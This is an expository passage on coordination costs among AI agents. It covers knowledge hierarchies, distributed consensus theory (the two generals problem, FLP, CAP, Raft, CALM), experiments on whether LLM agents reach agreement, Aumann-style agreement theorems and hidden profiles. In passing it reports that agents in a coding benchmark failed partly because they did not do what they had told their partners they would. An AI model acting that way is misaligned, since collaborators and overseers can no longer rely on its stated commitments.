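The survey *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reports another finding from US law firms that fits the theory: more knowledgeable partners work with more knowledgeable associates, who can handle the easier questions for them.

### Describing the problem

Even when a worker knows whom to ask, how long the helper needs depends on how well the worker describes the problem. Garicano and Prat illustrate this with an example based on a model they published with Jacques Crémer in 2007. A salesman hears customers' problems, each represented by a number between 0 and 1, and describes them to an engineer. The two share a code of only two words, one for problems below a cutoff and one for problems above it. The engineer's work is proportional to the width of the range covered by the salesman's word.

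If all problems are equally common, the best cutoff is 0.5. If the frequency of a problem *z* is (1 − *b*) + 2*bz*, where *b* is between −1 and 1 and measures how uneven the frequencies are, the best cutoff is

(3*b* − 2 + √(3*b*² + 4))/(6*b*)

When *b* = 1, problems near 1 are the most common and the best cutoff is 0.61. The word for high problems covers a narrower range than the word for low ones, but the salesman uses it 63% of the time. In general, a good code has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

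Now suppose a second unit has the opposite pattern, with problems near 0 the most common. Its best cutoff is 0.39.

| Code a unit uses | Engineer's average work |
|---|---|
| Its own best code | 0.47 |
| A common code with the cutoff at 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The other unit's best code | 0.57 |

A separate code saves each unit about 6% of its engineer's work compared with a common code. But a salesman with two customers can't pass one to an idle engineer in the other unit unless the units share a code. Suppose each salesman has two customers with probability *p*, none with probability *p* and one otherwise, and each engineer can serve only one customer. If searching the whole range would cost the engineer 1.5 times the value of a solved problem, the common code is better when *p* is above about 0.34. Below that, the units help each other too rarely to make up for the common code's less precise words.

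A manager who knows both units' codes can translate between them, so each unit can keep its own code. Garicano and Prat find that this works best when vague descriptions are costly and the translator is cheap to employ. Alternatively, the units can share a common code and do without such a manager. Robert Herbold, a former chief operating officer of Microsoft, observed that centralizing some of the company's systems brought benefits that people usually associate with decentralization.

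### Finding the right AI copy

A hierarchy of expertise adds little when all its members are copies of one AI model. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to Garicano's model in a 2024 paper. According to Balsinde's summary in *Introducing AI Agents*, all the AI agents in their model have the same fixed knowledge, so a hierarchy made up only of AI is pointless. If one copy can't solve a problem, a copy above it can't either. Real language models are partly random, so a second copy may succeed where the first failed, but the first might also have succeeded by trying again.

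In their model, AI can still work in hierarchies with people. A basic AI that can work on its own does routine tasks and passes exceptions to human experts, who benefit because they can help more workers. An AI that can only give advice mostly benefits the least knowledgeable people, who get stuck most often.

Garicano (2025) argues in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* that the value of human helpers' time depends on whether computing power is scarce. If there are always more problems worth solving than computers to work on them, their time remains valuable even when AI is very capable. If computing power is practically free and autonomous AI knows more than nearly everyone, AI does most of the work and people may contribute nothing.

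The helper formula shows how quickly people could become a bottleneck before that point. Suppose an AI copy takes one minute per problem and solves 99% of problems alone, while a person needs ten minutes to answer a question. Then *h* is 10, and one person can serve only ten copies. A million copies would need 100,000 people. Making the copies faster but no more capable would increase that number.

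A hierarchy of AI models makes more sense if the models differ in cost and ability. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and solves 80%, while a large one costs 10 units and solves everything. Sending 100 questions straight to the large model costs 1,000 units. If the small model tries them first and passes on its 20 failures, the total is 300.

This depends on the small model detecting its failures, as workers in Garicano's model always do. If it detects only half of them, the cost falls further, to 200, but users get ten wrong answers. A test therefore has to count errors as well as costs, or a system that misses more failures will look better. The operator could instead sort questions by difficulty before any model tries them, which avoids failed attempts but requires estimating difficulty well from the question alone.

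Equal skill doesn't help a copy that needs a fact from another copy's context. Suppose only one of 1,000 copies has read a file. A copy that needs a fact from that file and asks the others in random order will have to ask 500 of them on average to get it. Passing the question upwards may not help either. In Garicano's model, each level knows everything the level below knows and more, but an AI coordinator may have read only short summaries of what the other copies have seen.

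A directory of who has read what makes the search much shorter. With ten categories, ten subcategories in each and ten copies in each subcategory, three choices are enough to find the right copy. But someone has to keep the directory up to date, and a copy will consult it only if it knows it is missing something. Kodak's camera designers, for instance, had no reason to ask about a neighbouring part unless they knew it had changed.

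A copy can also read the file instead of asking about it. If the file is 100,000 tokens long and each question and answer takes 500 tokens, asking uses fewer tokens when the copy has fewer than 200 questions. Beyond 200, reading the whole file uses fewer, provided the copy has room for it in its context.

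## What does it cost to keep one agreed record in many places?

A directory of which copy has read what is useful only if every copy sees the current version. Keeping it on one machine would ensure that, but a crash would then make it unavailable to everyone, and distant users would wait for every lookup. Banks and airlines therefore keep important records on several machines and have to make those machines agree. Even if the machines all run the same program and never cheat, they can crash, and the messages between them can arrive late or not at all. Computer scientists have worked out quite precisely what agreement requires under these conditions.

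### Two generals who want to be certain

Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but if either attacks alone, he loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. Halpern and Moses (1990) use this old puzzle in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* to show what messages can't achieve.

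General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack yet. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B can't tell that it arrived, and he knows A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A can't tell whether that message arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, such as "A knows that B knows", but another level is always missing.

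To prove that no plan works, suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of messages arrive. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it got through. Since the plan never lets anyone attack alone, the other general must attack even if that message is lost, so the plan would work without it. Repeating the argument removes every message, so the generals would attack without communicating, which is impossible because they start with no agreement to attack. Generals who insist on certainty therefore never attack, even if every messenger gets through.

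Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and that when messages are unreliable, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. For example, if both generals have the same accurate clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

A public announcement works because it reaches everyone at the same moment. Suppose Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can tell if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she must be muddy, and Bob reasons the same way. If the father had whispered the same words to each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

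But generals who share a goal shouldn't insist on certainty. Suppose each messenger independently has a 90% chance of getting through, and a general waiting for a message attacks only if it arrives.

| Plan | Both attack | One attacks alone | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, no reply | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| A message and an acknowledgement | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| A message and two rounds of acknowledgement | 73% | 8% | 19% |
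| Three messengers with the same message, no reply | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

Acknowledgements make a lone attack slightly less likely, but they also prevent many attacks that would have succeeded. Sending the same order three times works much better, unless the enemy guards the only path and captures all three messengers.

### One machine that may have stopped

Agreement can fail even if every message eventually arrives. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) assume that the network delivers every message exactly once but may take any length of time to do so. The machines have no synchronized clocks, and at most one of them may stop without warning. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1, and all machines that decide must choose the same value. A protocol that always chooses 0 doesn't count. Under these assumptions, no deterministic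 protocol can guarantee that even one machine ever decides.

When a machine doesn't respond, the others can't tell whether it has stopped or is just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, it may still be running and have information that would have changed the decision.

The proof calls a situation *bivalent* if the group could still end up with either value. At least one starting situation must be bivalent. Otherwise, we could change the machines' starting values one at a time until we found two situations that differ in only one machine's starting value, one always leading to 0 and the other to 1. But if that machine stopped immediately, the others would see no difference and decide the same thing in both.

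Badly timed delays can then keep the situation bivalent. Suppose that delivering a particular message to machine P always settled the outcome. At some point, delivering it at once would lead to 0, while letting another step happen first would lead to 1. If that other step happens at a different machine, the two steps have the same result in either order, so the outcome can't differ. If it happens at P, suppose P stops responding before either step. The other machines have to decide without it, but P could then resume and take either path, one leading to 0 and the other to 1, even though the group has already decided. Both cases are contradictory, so some delay always keeps the decision open.

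Fischer and colleagues repeat this for each message in turn to construct a run in which the network delivers every message and no machine fails, yet no machine ever decides. The mere possibility of a failure is therefore enough to prevent a decision.

Fischer and colleagues wrote that consensus problems might still be solvable in practice, with more realistic assumptions about timing or a protocol that finishes with probability 1 instead of always. They also gave a protocol that works if a majority of the machines are running at the start and none stops later. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) is less careful, concluding that no consensus algorithm really exists.

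### When the network splits

Gilbert and Lynch (2002) show in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* that a system can't guarantee both consistency and availability during a *partition*, when no messages get through between two parts of the network. They call a system *consistent* if it behaves like a single machine handling one request at a time, so anyone who reads a record after a change sees the change. They call it *available* if every working machine eventually answers every request.

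Suppose two rescue posts each keep a copy of the list of searched streets, and the radio link between them fails. The northern post then marks Elm Street as searched, and someone asks the southern post whether any crew has been there. Without the link, the southern post can't tell whether the northern post has recorded a search. It can either give an answer that may be out of date or refuse to answer until the link returns.

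Whether rescuers should keep using a list that may be out of date depends on the mistake it could cause. An out-of-date list of streets might lead to a second search, which wastes an hour, so they should probably keep using it. But if the list records who has the last helicopter seat, an out-of-date copy could let the two posts promise the seat to different people.

With clocks, a machine can treat a message as lost after a time limit. A system that always answers can then give correct answers whenever the network is working, though it can still give outdated ones when messages are lost. Gilbert and Lynch prove that without clocks, such a system can't guarantee correct answers even when the network is working, because it can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one.

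Daniel Abadi pointed out in *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design* (2012) that keeping copies consistent takes time even when nothing is broken. New York and London are about 5,570 kilometres apart, and light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 28 milliseconds to cross. If someone changes a record in New York and someone in London reads it immediately afterwards, the change has to cross the ocean during either the write or the read. The two together must therefore take at least 28 milliseconds, or the reader will sometimes get an outdated answer. In practice, one of them usually waits for a full round trip of 56 milliseconds.

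### How a group of servers commits a write

The best-known practical protocols are Paxos, which Leslie Lamport devised, and Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014 as an easier one to understand. Both keep the record consistent even when messages are late, but to make progress they need the network to eventually deliver messages on time for long enough. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, explain that a value in Paxos is permanent once a majority of servers accept it.

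Suppose an airline runs Raft on five servers, one of which is the leader, and Ann books seat 12A:

1. The booking website sends the request to the leader.
2. The leader writes "12A: Ann" in its own log and sends the entry to the other four servers.
3. Each of them writes the entry in its log and confirms.
4. After two confirmations, three of the five servers have the entry. The leader marks it as committed and confirms the booking.
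5. The leader tells the others that the entry is committed, and any slow servers catch up later.

If the confirmations take 2, 12, 56 and 70 milliseconds, the booking is committed after 12 milliseconds. Waiting for every server would take 70 milliseconds, and a single crashed server would then stop all bookings.

If the leader crashes, the other servers stop receiving its regular messages. Each waits a random time before standing for election, so they rarely all stand at once. Identical processors break symmetry the same way when they choose a leader. A candidate needs three votes, and no server votes for a candidate whose log is behind its own. Any three of the five servers include at least one that has Ann's entry, so the new leader must have it too.

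Elections can fail repeatedly if delays are bad enough, and Fischer and colleagues proved that this endless indecision is unavoidable. But the servers never commit the same seat to two people. If a partition leaves three servers on one side and two on the other, the three keep accepting bookings and the two stop.

In *Spanner* (2012), Corbett and colleagues reported how long writes took in Google's database of that name, which uses the Paxos protocol to keep its copies in agreement. With servers less than a millisecond apart, a write took about 14 milliseconds, including a deliberate wait of about five to allow for small errors in the servers' clocks. Google's advertising system kept copies of its data on both coasts of the United States. Its commits took an average of 72 milliseconds when they involved one site and 103 when they involved several. Unrelated commits can overlap, but a thousand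 commits that each depend on the one before would take about 103 seconds at the slower average.

### When the members communicate in text

A database server can compare two entries almost instantly, so most of its delay comes from distance and storage. For AI agents that reason in text, writing a message can take much longer than sending it. A model writing 1,000 tokens a second takes half a second to write a 500-token explanation, about nine times the 56 milliseconds a signal takes to travel from New York to London and back. The agent that receives the explanation then has to read it and work out what it changes.

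Even checking for agreement can take work. Servers can compare entries character by character, but agents may word the same answer differently. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used a separate prompt to judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing.

Ruan and colleagues timed three models as they answered questions in rounds, reading each other's reasoning in between. On school mathematics, the fastest model took 1.3 seconds per round and the slowest took 15.2. On competition problems, the times were 5.8 and 370.6 seconds. A network message could cross the Atlantic and back more than 6,000 times in the longer of these. Much of that time went on solving the problem, which a single agent would also have to do, so the coordination cost is mainly the time the faster models spend waiting. A protocol that stopped as soon as enough models agreed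 cut the average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20, and accuracy stayed within 2.5% of the original.

An agent's context can also fall out of date. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) compares what an agent has read to a cached copy, which a computer keeps so that it doesn't have to fetch the original again. If someone changes a file after an agent has read it, the old version stays in the agent's context.

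*CoAgent* (2026) gives an example in which one agent was replacing a live service's faulty software image while another was setting up a test version that had to match the live one. The second agent had read the live service's settings before the repair, so it gave the test version the faulty image. Giving each agent its own part of the system to change wouldn't have helped, because neither changed anything belonging to the other. The agents could have taken turns, but then they would have lost the benefit of working at the same time.

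### Work that needs no agreement

Suppose the two rescue posts exchange their lists of searched streets whenever the radio works. If a post's list shows that a crew has searched Elm Street, no later message can make that wrong. But if someone asks which streets nobody has searched, any message still on its way could change the answer, so a post can't answer safely until it knows it has received every message.

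A program is *monotonic* if new information can add to its answers but never makes it withdraw one. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program can run consistently on many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. According to *Keeping CALM* (2019), this is because monotonic programs are safe even when information is missing. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured the theorem in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues proved a version of it in 2013.

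Even without coordination, the posts have to send each other their lists, but neither has to wait for confirmation that nothing is missing. Many programs mix work that needs coordination with work that doesn't. An airline can collect requests for a seat without coordination, since a new request doesn't cancel an old one. But it has to coordinate before declaring who asked first, because an earlier request may still be on its way.

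The theorem also assumes that messages can take any amount of time to arrive. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that half of the theorem fails when machines broadcast in synchronized rounds, because some computations that aren't monotonic then also count as free of coordination. This is probably because each machine can infer from the end of a round that no more messages are coming, although keeping the rounds synchronized is itself a form of coordination.

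Earlier results showed only that non-monotonic programs need coordination somewhere. *Complete CALM* (2026) addresses what that coordination must accomplish and where it belongs.

### Can language-model agents agree by talking?

Language models don't follow a protocol like Raft unless someone builds it into the system around them. Several experiments have tested whether they can reach agreement just by exchanging messages.

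In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) put copies of a model in networks of 4 to 16 agents, where each could write only to its neighbours. All agents in a network had to choose the same value, 0 or 1. The best models succeeded in 99% to 100% of networks, and the weakest in 67%. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 85% of these small networks, but in almost none with 100 agents.

Choosing a number from a wider range was harder. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and told the group to settle on one of those numbers. Every agent could see every proposal, and none preferred a particular number. With no saboteurs, only 41.6% of groups succeeded within 50 rounds, and most of the failed groups ran out of time. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Both models were small,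 but the one with 14 billion parameters succeeded 67.4% of the time and the one with 8 billion only 15.8%. Warning the larger model that saboteurs might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The rule "everyone takes the lowest starting number" would have solved the problem in one round. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that a simple rule helps even when models still choose the number. Without saboteurs, fifteen copies of an even smaller model agreed in 60% to 90% of runs. When the experimenters removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw them, the copies agreed in all ten runs. So at least some of these groups failed because they lacked a procedure.

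When agents discuss questions instead of arbitrary numbers, they often agree easily. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that disagreement shrank exponentially as agents exchanged opinions. The opinion they settled on depended mostly on the topic and the models' biases, and little on their initial opinions. This may be why agents agree more easily on questions than on arbitrary numbers, since copies of one model can favor the same answer on a topic, while no number between 0 and 50 stands out.

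Agents can agree easily and still be wrong. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The agents reached full agreement more often than the people had, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. On a version of the puzzle whose answer they couldn't have memorized, the groups in reasoning mode agreed almost every time, mostly on wrong answers.

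Whether agreement lasts seems to depend on the model. Ruan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of its answers to 100 general-knowledge questions after seeing other models' answers, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed one. A majority that includes weak models can therefore disappear in the next round. Llama was often right to switch, though, since its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. In the twelve-round debates in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), changes became rare as agreement spread. Groups of three that started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

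Agents working on shared files have to agree on who edits what, and when. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave programming jobs to teams of up to five agents. When the agents chose their own tasks, they edited the same files at the same time, overwrote each other's work and started tasks before the parts they needed were ready. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks the experimenters had assigned in advance.

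Talking doesn't always prevent such conflicts. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each had to add a feature to the same program, and the features required changes to overlapping code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent building both features. Newer models may do better, but these pairs failed partly because agents didn't do what they had told their partners they would. A Raft server keeps any committed entry it has confirmed, so the other servers can build on it, but these agents couldn't rely on each other's promises in the same way.

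## Do agents with the same goals come to the same beliefs?

Agents that share a goal and a consistent record can still block each other if they draw different conclusions from that record. Suppose ten people are stuck in either a school or a church, and two rescuers have one boat and time for one trip. One rescuer is 80% sure the people are in the school, and the other is 80% sure they are in the church. Each expects to save eight people by going to the building he thinks is right and two by going to the other. So each has a reason to take the boat's keys, just as he would if he cared only about the people in one building. He also has a reason to keep quiet about a report that favours the other building, if he thinks it would mislead his colleague.

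This is a coordination cost under the two-part test because neither rescuer is selfish and a single mind would go where it thought best. Radner's definition of a team rules out this cost by requiring members to have common beliefs as well as common interests. Whether real agents can reach common beliefs by talking depends mostly on why their beliefs differ.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who have a common prior and update it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. He proved that if their *posteriors* for an event (the probabilities they hold after updating) are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence.

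To prove this, let *P* be the set of situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's posterior must be the same number, *q*₁, whatever she might have seen within *P*, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over everything she might have seen still gives *q*₁, so *q*₁ is the probability of the event given *P* alone. By the same reasoning, the second person's posterior, *q*₂, is also the probability of the event given *P* alone. With a common prior there is only one such probability, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

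Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states, which we can picture as four houses where a caller might be. Houses 1 and 4 have two storeys. Alice knows whether the caller is in the first two houses or the last two, and Bob knows only whether the caller is in house 4. If the caller is in house 1, Alice puts the chance that the caller is in a two-storey house at 1/2, while Bob, who has ruled out house 4, puts it at 1/3. They disagree even though each can work out the other's figure.

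If they start talking, Alice says 1/2, which Bob expected, and Bob says 1/3, which Alice expected. Then Alice says 1/2 again. If the caller had been in house 3, Alice would have learned from Bob's answer that the caller wasn't in house 4, and she would have switched to 0. Since she didn't, Bob can rule out house 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two agents who take turns stating their estimates always end up agreeing if they have a common prior and each can distinguish only finitely many situations. They also showed that the agents can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of steps before they agree, so an argument that seems stuck may still be making progress.

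### How long agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that two agents with a common prior will agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree within 0.25 with probability at least 75%, and at most 1,000 to agree within 0.1 with probability at least 90%. Aaronson began with the conjecture that honest people disagree because the conversation would take too long, but ended up rejecting it.

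The proof uses the square of an agent's estimate, averaged over all the situations the prior allows. This average rises as the agent learns more, because better-informed estimates are more spread out. As long as the agents still disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message leaves the receiver's average more than δε² above the sender's. The average can't exceed 1, so disagreement this large can last at most 1/(δε²) messages.

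The agents can report whether their estimate is above, below or close to the estimate of an outsider who shares their prior but has seen only the messages, rather than sending exact numbers. Each report takes two bits, so for a fixed δ the total is still on the order of 1/ε² bits. The constant in the proof is large, at 3,072, though Aaronson didn't try to reduce it. He also gives an example in which trading estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages but a cleverer protocol needs only two short ones.

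People don't argue as if they had a common prior. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. If they were Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, not something closer to his original 5%. His own evidence might still move it a little above or below 90%.

Working out what each message implies is much harder than sending it. Alice has to consider everything Bob might have seen, what he would have concluded from her earlier messages in each case, and so on. Aaronson's procedure does this by random sampling. The amount of sampling doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he concedes is impractical.

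*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a similar bound for two agents with a common prior who want to agree within 0.5 half the time, a very weak standard. The number of sampling steps has about 19 trillion digits. This comes from a formula for any number of agents. Aaronson's formula for two agents gives a number with somewhat more than 10,000 digits, which is also infeasible. But both figures are upper limits for agents that imitate perfect Bayesians so well that an observer could hardly tell the difference. Agents with lower standards might agree in far fewer steps.

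### Agreeing without pooling what they know

Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the group earns a point for correctly saying whether the coins match. Neither can work out the answer from one coin, so both put the chance of a match at one half. They agree at once, and trading more estimates won't help, because each would have said one half whichever side had come up. They earn half a point on average. If Alice had told Bob which side she saw, he would have known the answer and they would have earned a full point, so the coordination cost is half a point.

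Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that trading estimates rarely leads to a different answer from sharing evidence directly. For example, if Bob's coin is slightly bent and lands heads 51% of the time, Alice's estimate is 51% when she sees heads and 49% when she sees tails. Her estimate now reveals how her coin landed, so Bob knows the answer. But this result depends on exact estimates. If Alice rounds to the nearest ten percent, she says 50% either way.

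Agents can also agree confidently without pooling what they know. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) describes an example in which Alice and Bob each see their own coin and estimate whether the two coins match. Both also see a third coin. If it lands heads, their own coins match 90% of the time, and if tails, they differ 90% of the time. Alice and Bob immediately agree with 90% confidence and are wrong one time in ten, although sharing what their own coins show would let them be right every time.

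Agreement is a poor sign of accuracy in the coin example because neither coin is informative without the other. It is a better sign when the agents' evidence overlaps or can be added together. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that when two Bayesians with a common prior agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything they have seen. This result is useful if, for example, each has counted some of the votes in an election, but it doesn't help with the coins, because no weighted sum of two fair coins predicts a match better than always saying one half.

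*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that when agents have to choose an action, they can agree at once on one worth just 1/32, on a scale up to 1. This happens even in some problems where an ideal conversation takes only 10 bits. Talking until the agreement is certain to last can take longer than telling each other everything. With a million possible observations, an agent can describe its own in 20 bits, but the number of steps to lasting agreement can grow in proportion to the number of possible observations.

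Agents do better to design their conversation around the decision than to trade opinions until they match. Bedaywi and colleagues give an efficient method for designing such conversations, and its results come close to those of the best short conversation. The conversations it produces can be exponentially longer than the shortest possible one, but their length doesn't depend on how many things the agents might have observed.

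### Forecasters who aren't perfect

Agents don't have to be perfect Bayesians to reach agreement. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and a computer model that see different facts about each patient. They trade predictions until their predictions are close, and then learn what happened. Both have to be *calibrated*, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. This must also hold among only the cases where the other party had just given a particular prediction, such as 60%.

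If both parties meet this condition over many cases, they agree within ε in all but a fraction δ of them after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, the same limit as Aaronson's. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones. If they exchange only recommended treatments, the limit falls to 1/(δε). When δ and ε are both 0.1, that reduces it from 1,000 rounds to 100. Collina and colleagues extend the results to larger groups, in which nobody has to speak more often than in a pair.

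Calibration is much easier to achieve than perfect rationality, and software can calibrate a model by adjusting its predictions. But this requires a long series of cases with known outcomes, which a team doesn't have when it faces a one-off, unfamiliar problem.

Agents that exchange only recommendations may also agree quickly on the wrong action. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice has two clues and Bob has one, and Alice can't interpret her second clue without knowing Bob's. We can imagine they are deciding whether to try a plan. Alice uses her first clue to estimate a 70% chance of success, and Bob uses his to lower the estimate to 55%. From that number, Alice can infer what Bob saw, interpret her second clue and lower the estimate to 45%, so they drop the plan. If they had shared only recommendations, they might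 have agreed to try it before Alice could use her second clue.

If they can say only "go" or "stop", Alice and Bob both say "go". Alice learns nothing from Bob's answer, because he would have said "go" whatever his clue was. They go ahead with a plan that will probably fail. With the numbers in this example, agents who share only their choice of action choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

But probabilities help only if they are reliable. Shi and colleagues gave language models different views of a maze and found that the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful to their partners than proposed moves. Correcting the probabilities for the models' past errors consistently improved the results across the models tested.

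### When the starting beliefs differ

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to agents with different priors. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He didn't consider this conclusive, because such people might suspect each other of biased reasoning. In 1995, the economist Stephen Morris called this kind of public disagreement perhaps the most compelling argument against assuming common priors.

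Aaronson summarizes Robin Hanson's argument that rational people should have the same prior. In Hanson's view, Alice should ask why she has her prior and not Bob's, and if she has it by an accident of genes or upbringing, she has no good reason to give it more weight than his. Aaronson replies that understanding someone's prior is very different from adopting it, and that Alice's prior is part of what makes her Alice. He concludes that the common prior is not a useful idealization for explaining disagreement.

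Shared evidence can eventually overcome different priors. *Change My View?* (2026) cites a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which shows that two Bayesians who see the same complete and endless stream of evidence will converge, provided neither has a dogmatic prior. But most teams have to act sooner. Suppose one agent starts 99% sure that a plan works and the other starts 99% sure that it doesn't. They then see test results that are each twice as likely if the plan works as if it doesn't. After five results, the optimist is almost certain the plan works and the sceptic gives it a 24% chance, so they still want to do opposite things. The sceptic needs ten results to reach 91%.

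Disagreement can also come from computation. Two agents with the same prior and the same data may differ because one has made an arithmetic mistake or stopped thinking sooner. Hanson showed that, under certain assumptions, agents with limited computing power who agree to disagree about the world must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world. Agents might settle that kind of disagreement by checking each other's working, but more observations won't necessarily help.

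Nayebi estimates how much more agents must communicate when they lack a common prior. In his method, agents exchange messages until their remaining beliefs could have come from one common prior, and then continue much as Aaronson's agents do. For a single question, the upper limit on the number of messages in the first stage is proportional to the number of possible states times the square of the number of agents. If the answer depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion possible states. Agents with a common prior can skip this stage, and the number of states no longer affects the limit.

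For one class of protocols, Nayebi also proves that the worst cases require communication proportional to the number of states times the distance between the priors. Even a small difference in priors could therefore require a lot of communication. He presents his results as limits on aligning AI with many human values and recommends agreeing on a short list. But the agents in his model all evaluate the same objectives and differ only in their beliefs and information, so the results also apply to agents that already share their goals.

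### Do AI copies have a common prior?

Two fresh copies of a model have the same weights, so they are probably closer to having a common prior than any two people are. But *TRACE* (2026), a proposed format for auditing AI agents' decisions, cautions that agents built on one base model "only approximate the common-prior setting".

If a model followed Bayes' rule, we could treat its weights as the prior and its context as the evidence. Copies with different contexts would then be like Alice and Bob, and their estimates would converge as they traded them. But language models often depart from Bayes' rule. Their stated probabilities can be too extreme or too mild, and Shi and colleagues cite evidence that models shift towards the previous speaker's answer regardless of the evidence in their own contexts. Two such copies might agree because one adopted the other's answer without gaining any information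 from it.

Random sampling can make copies disagree even when their contexts are identical. Suppose each copy's stated probability varies around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two copies would then differ by more than 10 points about 48% of the time. If each copy averaged 25 separate answers, they would almost never differ by that much. Copies should therefore check whether a disagreement remains after averaging before they spend time discussing it.

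Further training is harder to deal with because it changes the weights. Some of the resulting differences in belief reflect information. A copy trained on hospital records may be right to distrust a treatment even if it cannot list the cases that taught it to. Copies could pass on some of this knowledge by trading estimates, but not by sharing contexts. If the difference comes from something arbitrary, such as the order of the training data, Hanson's argument seems stronger for copies than for people. Developers can tell two copies exactly how their training differed, and a copy that knows it got its training by chance has little reason to favour its own beliefs.

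The models' biases influenced the discussions in Yazici and colleagues' study, which is consistent with a strong common prior. But a common prior can be wrong, as it may have been in Shao's groups, so agreement between copies is weak evidence that they are right.

Copies can also share evidence more completely than people can. Two copies that disagree can give their full contexts to a third, which would see both coins in the matching problem and know the answer. If each context is 100,000 tokens long, the third copy has to read 200,000 tokens, while trading two estimates takes only a handful. Sharing full contexts is worthwhile only for important decisions, and only if everything fits in one context.

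When pooling evidence takes too much time or effort, agents can still avoid blocking each other by agreeing on a way to choose between their plans. If the two rescuers toss a coin to decide whose plan the boat follows, each expects to save five people, compared with none if they argue until it is too late to make the trip.

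## Why do cooperative discussions miss what only one member knows?

In what psychologists call a *hidden profile*, the facts that everyone knows favour a worse option, while the facts that favour a better one are scattered, a few to each member. Disagreement would at least show the members that they have something to discuss. If they all start out favouring the same option, they have little reason to ask what the others know, and the group can make a mistake that they could have avoided by pooling their facts.

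Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example in which three people choose between A and B, and all the facts are equally convincing:

| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to everyone | 1 | 4 |
| Known only to the first member | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to the second member | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to the third member | 2 | 0 |
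| What each member sees | 3 | 4 |
| What the group knows in total | 7 | 4 |

Every member sees more facts favoring B than A, so they would all vote for B without discussion. If they shared all their facts, they would all prefer A.

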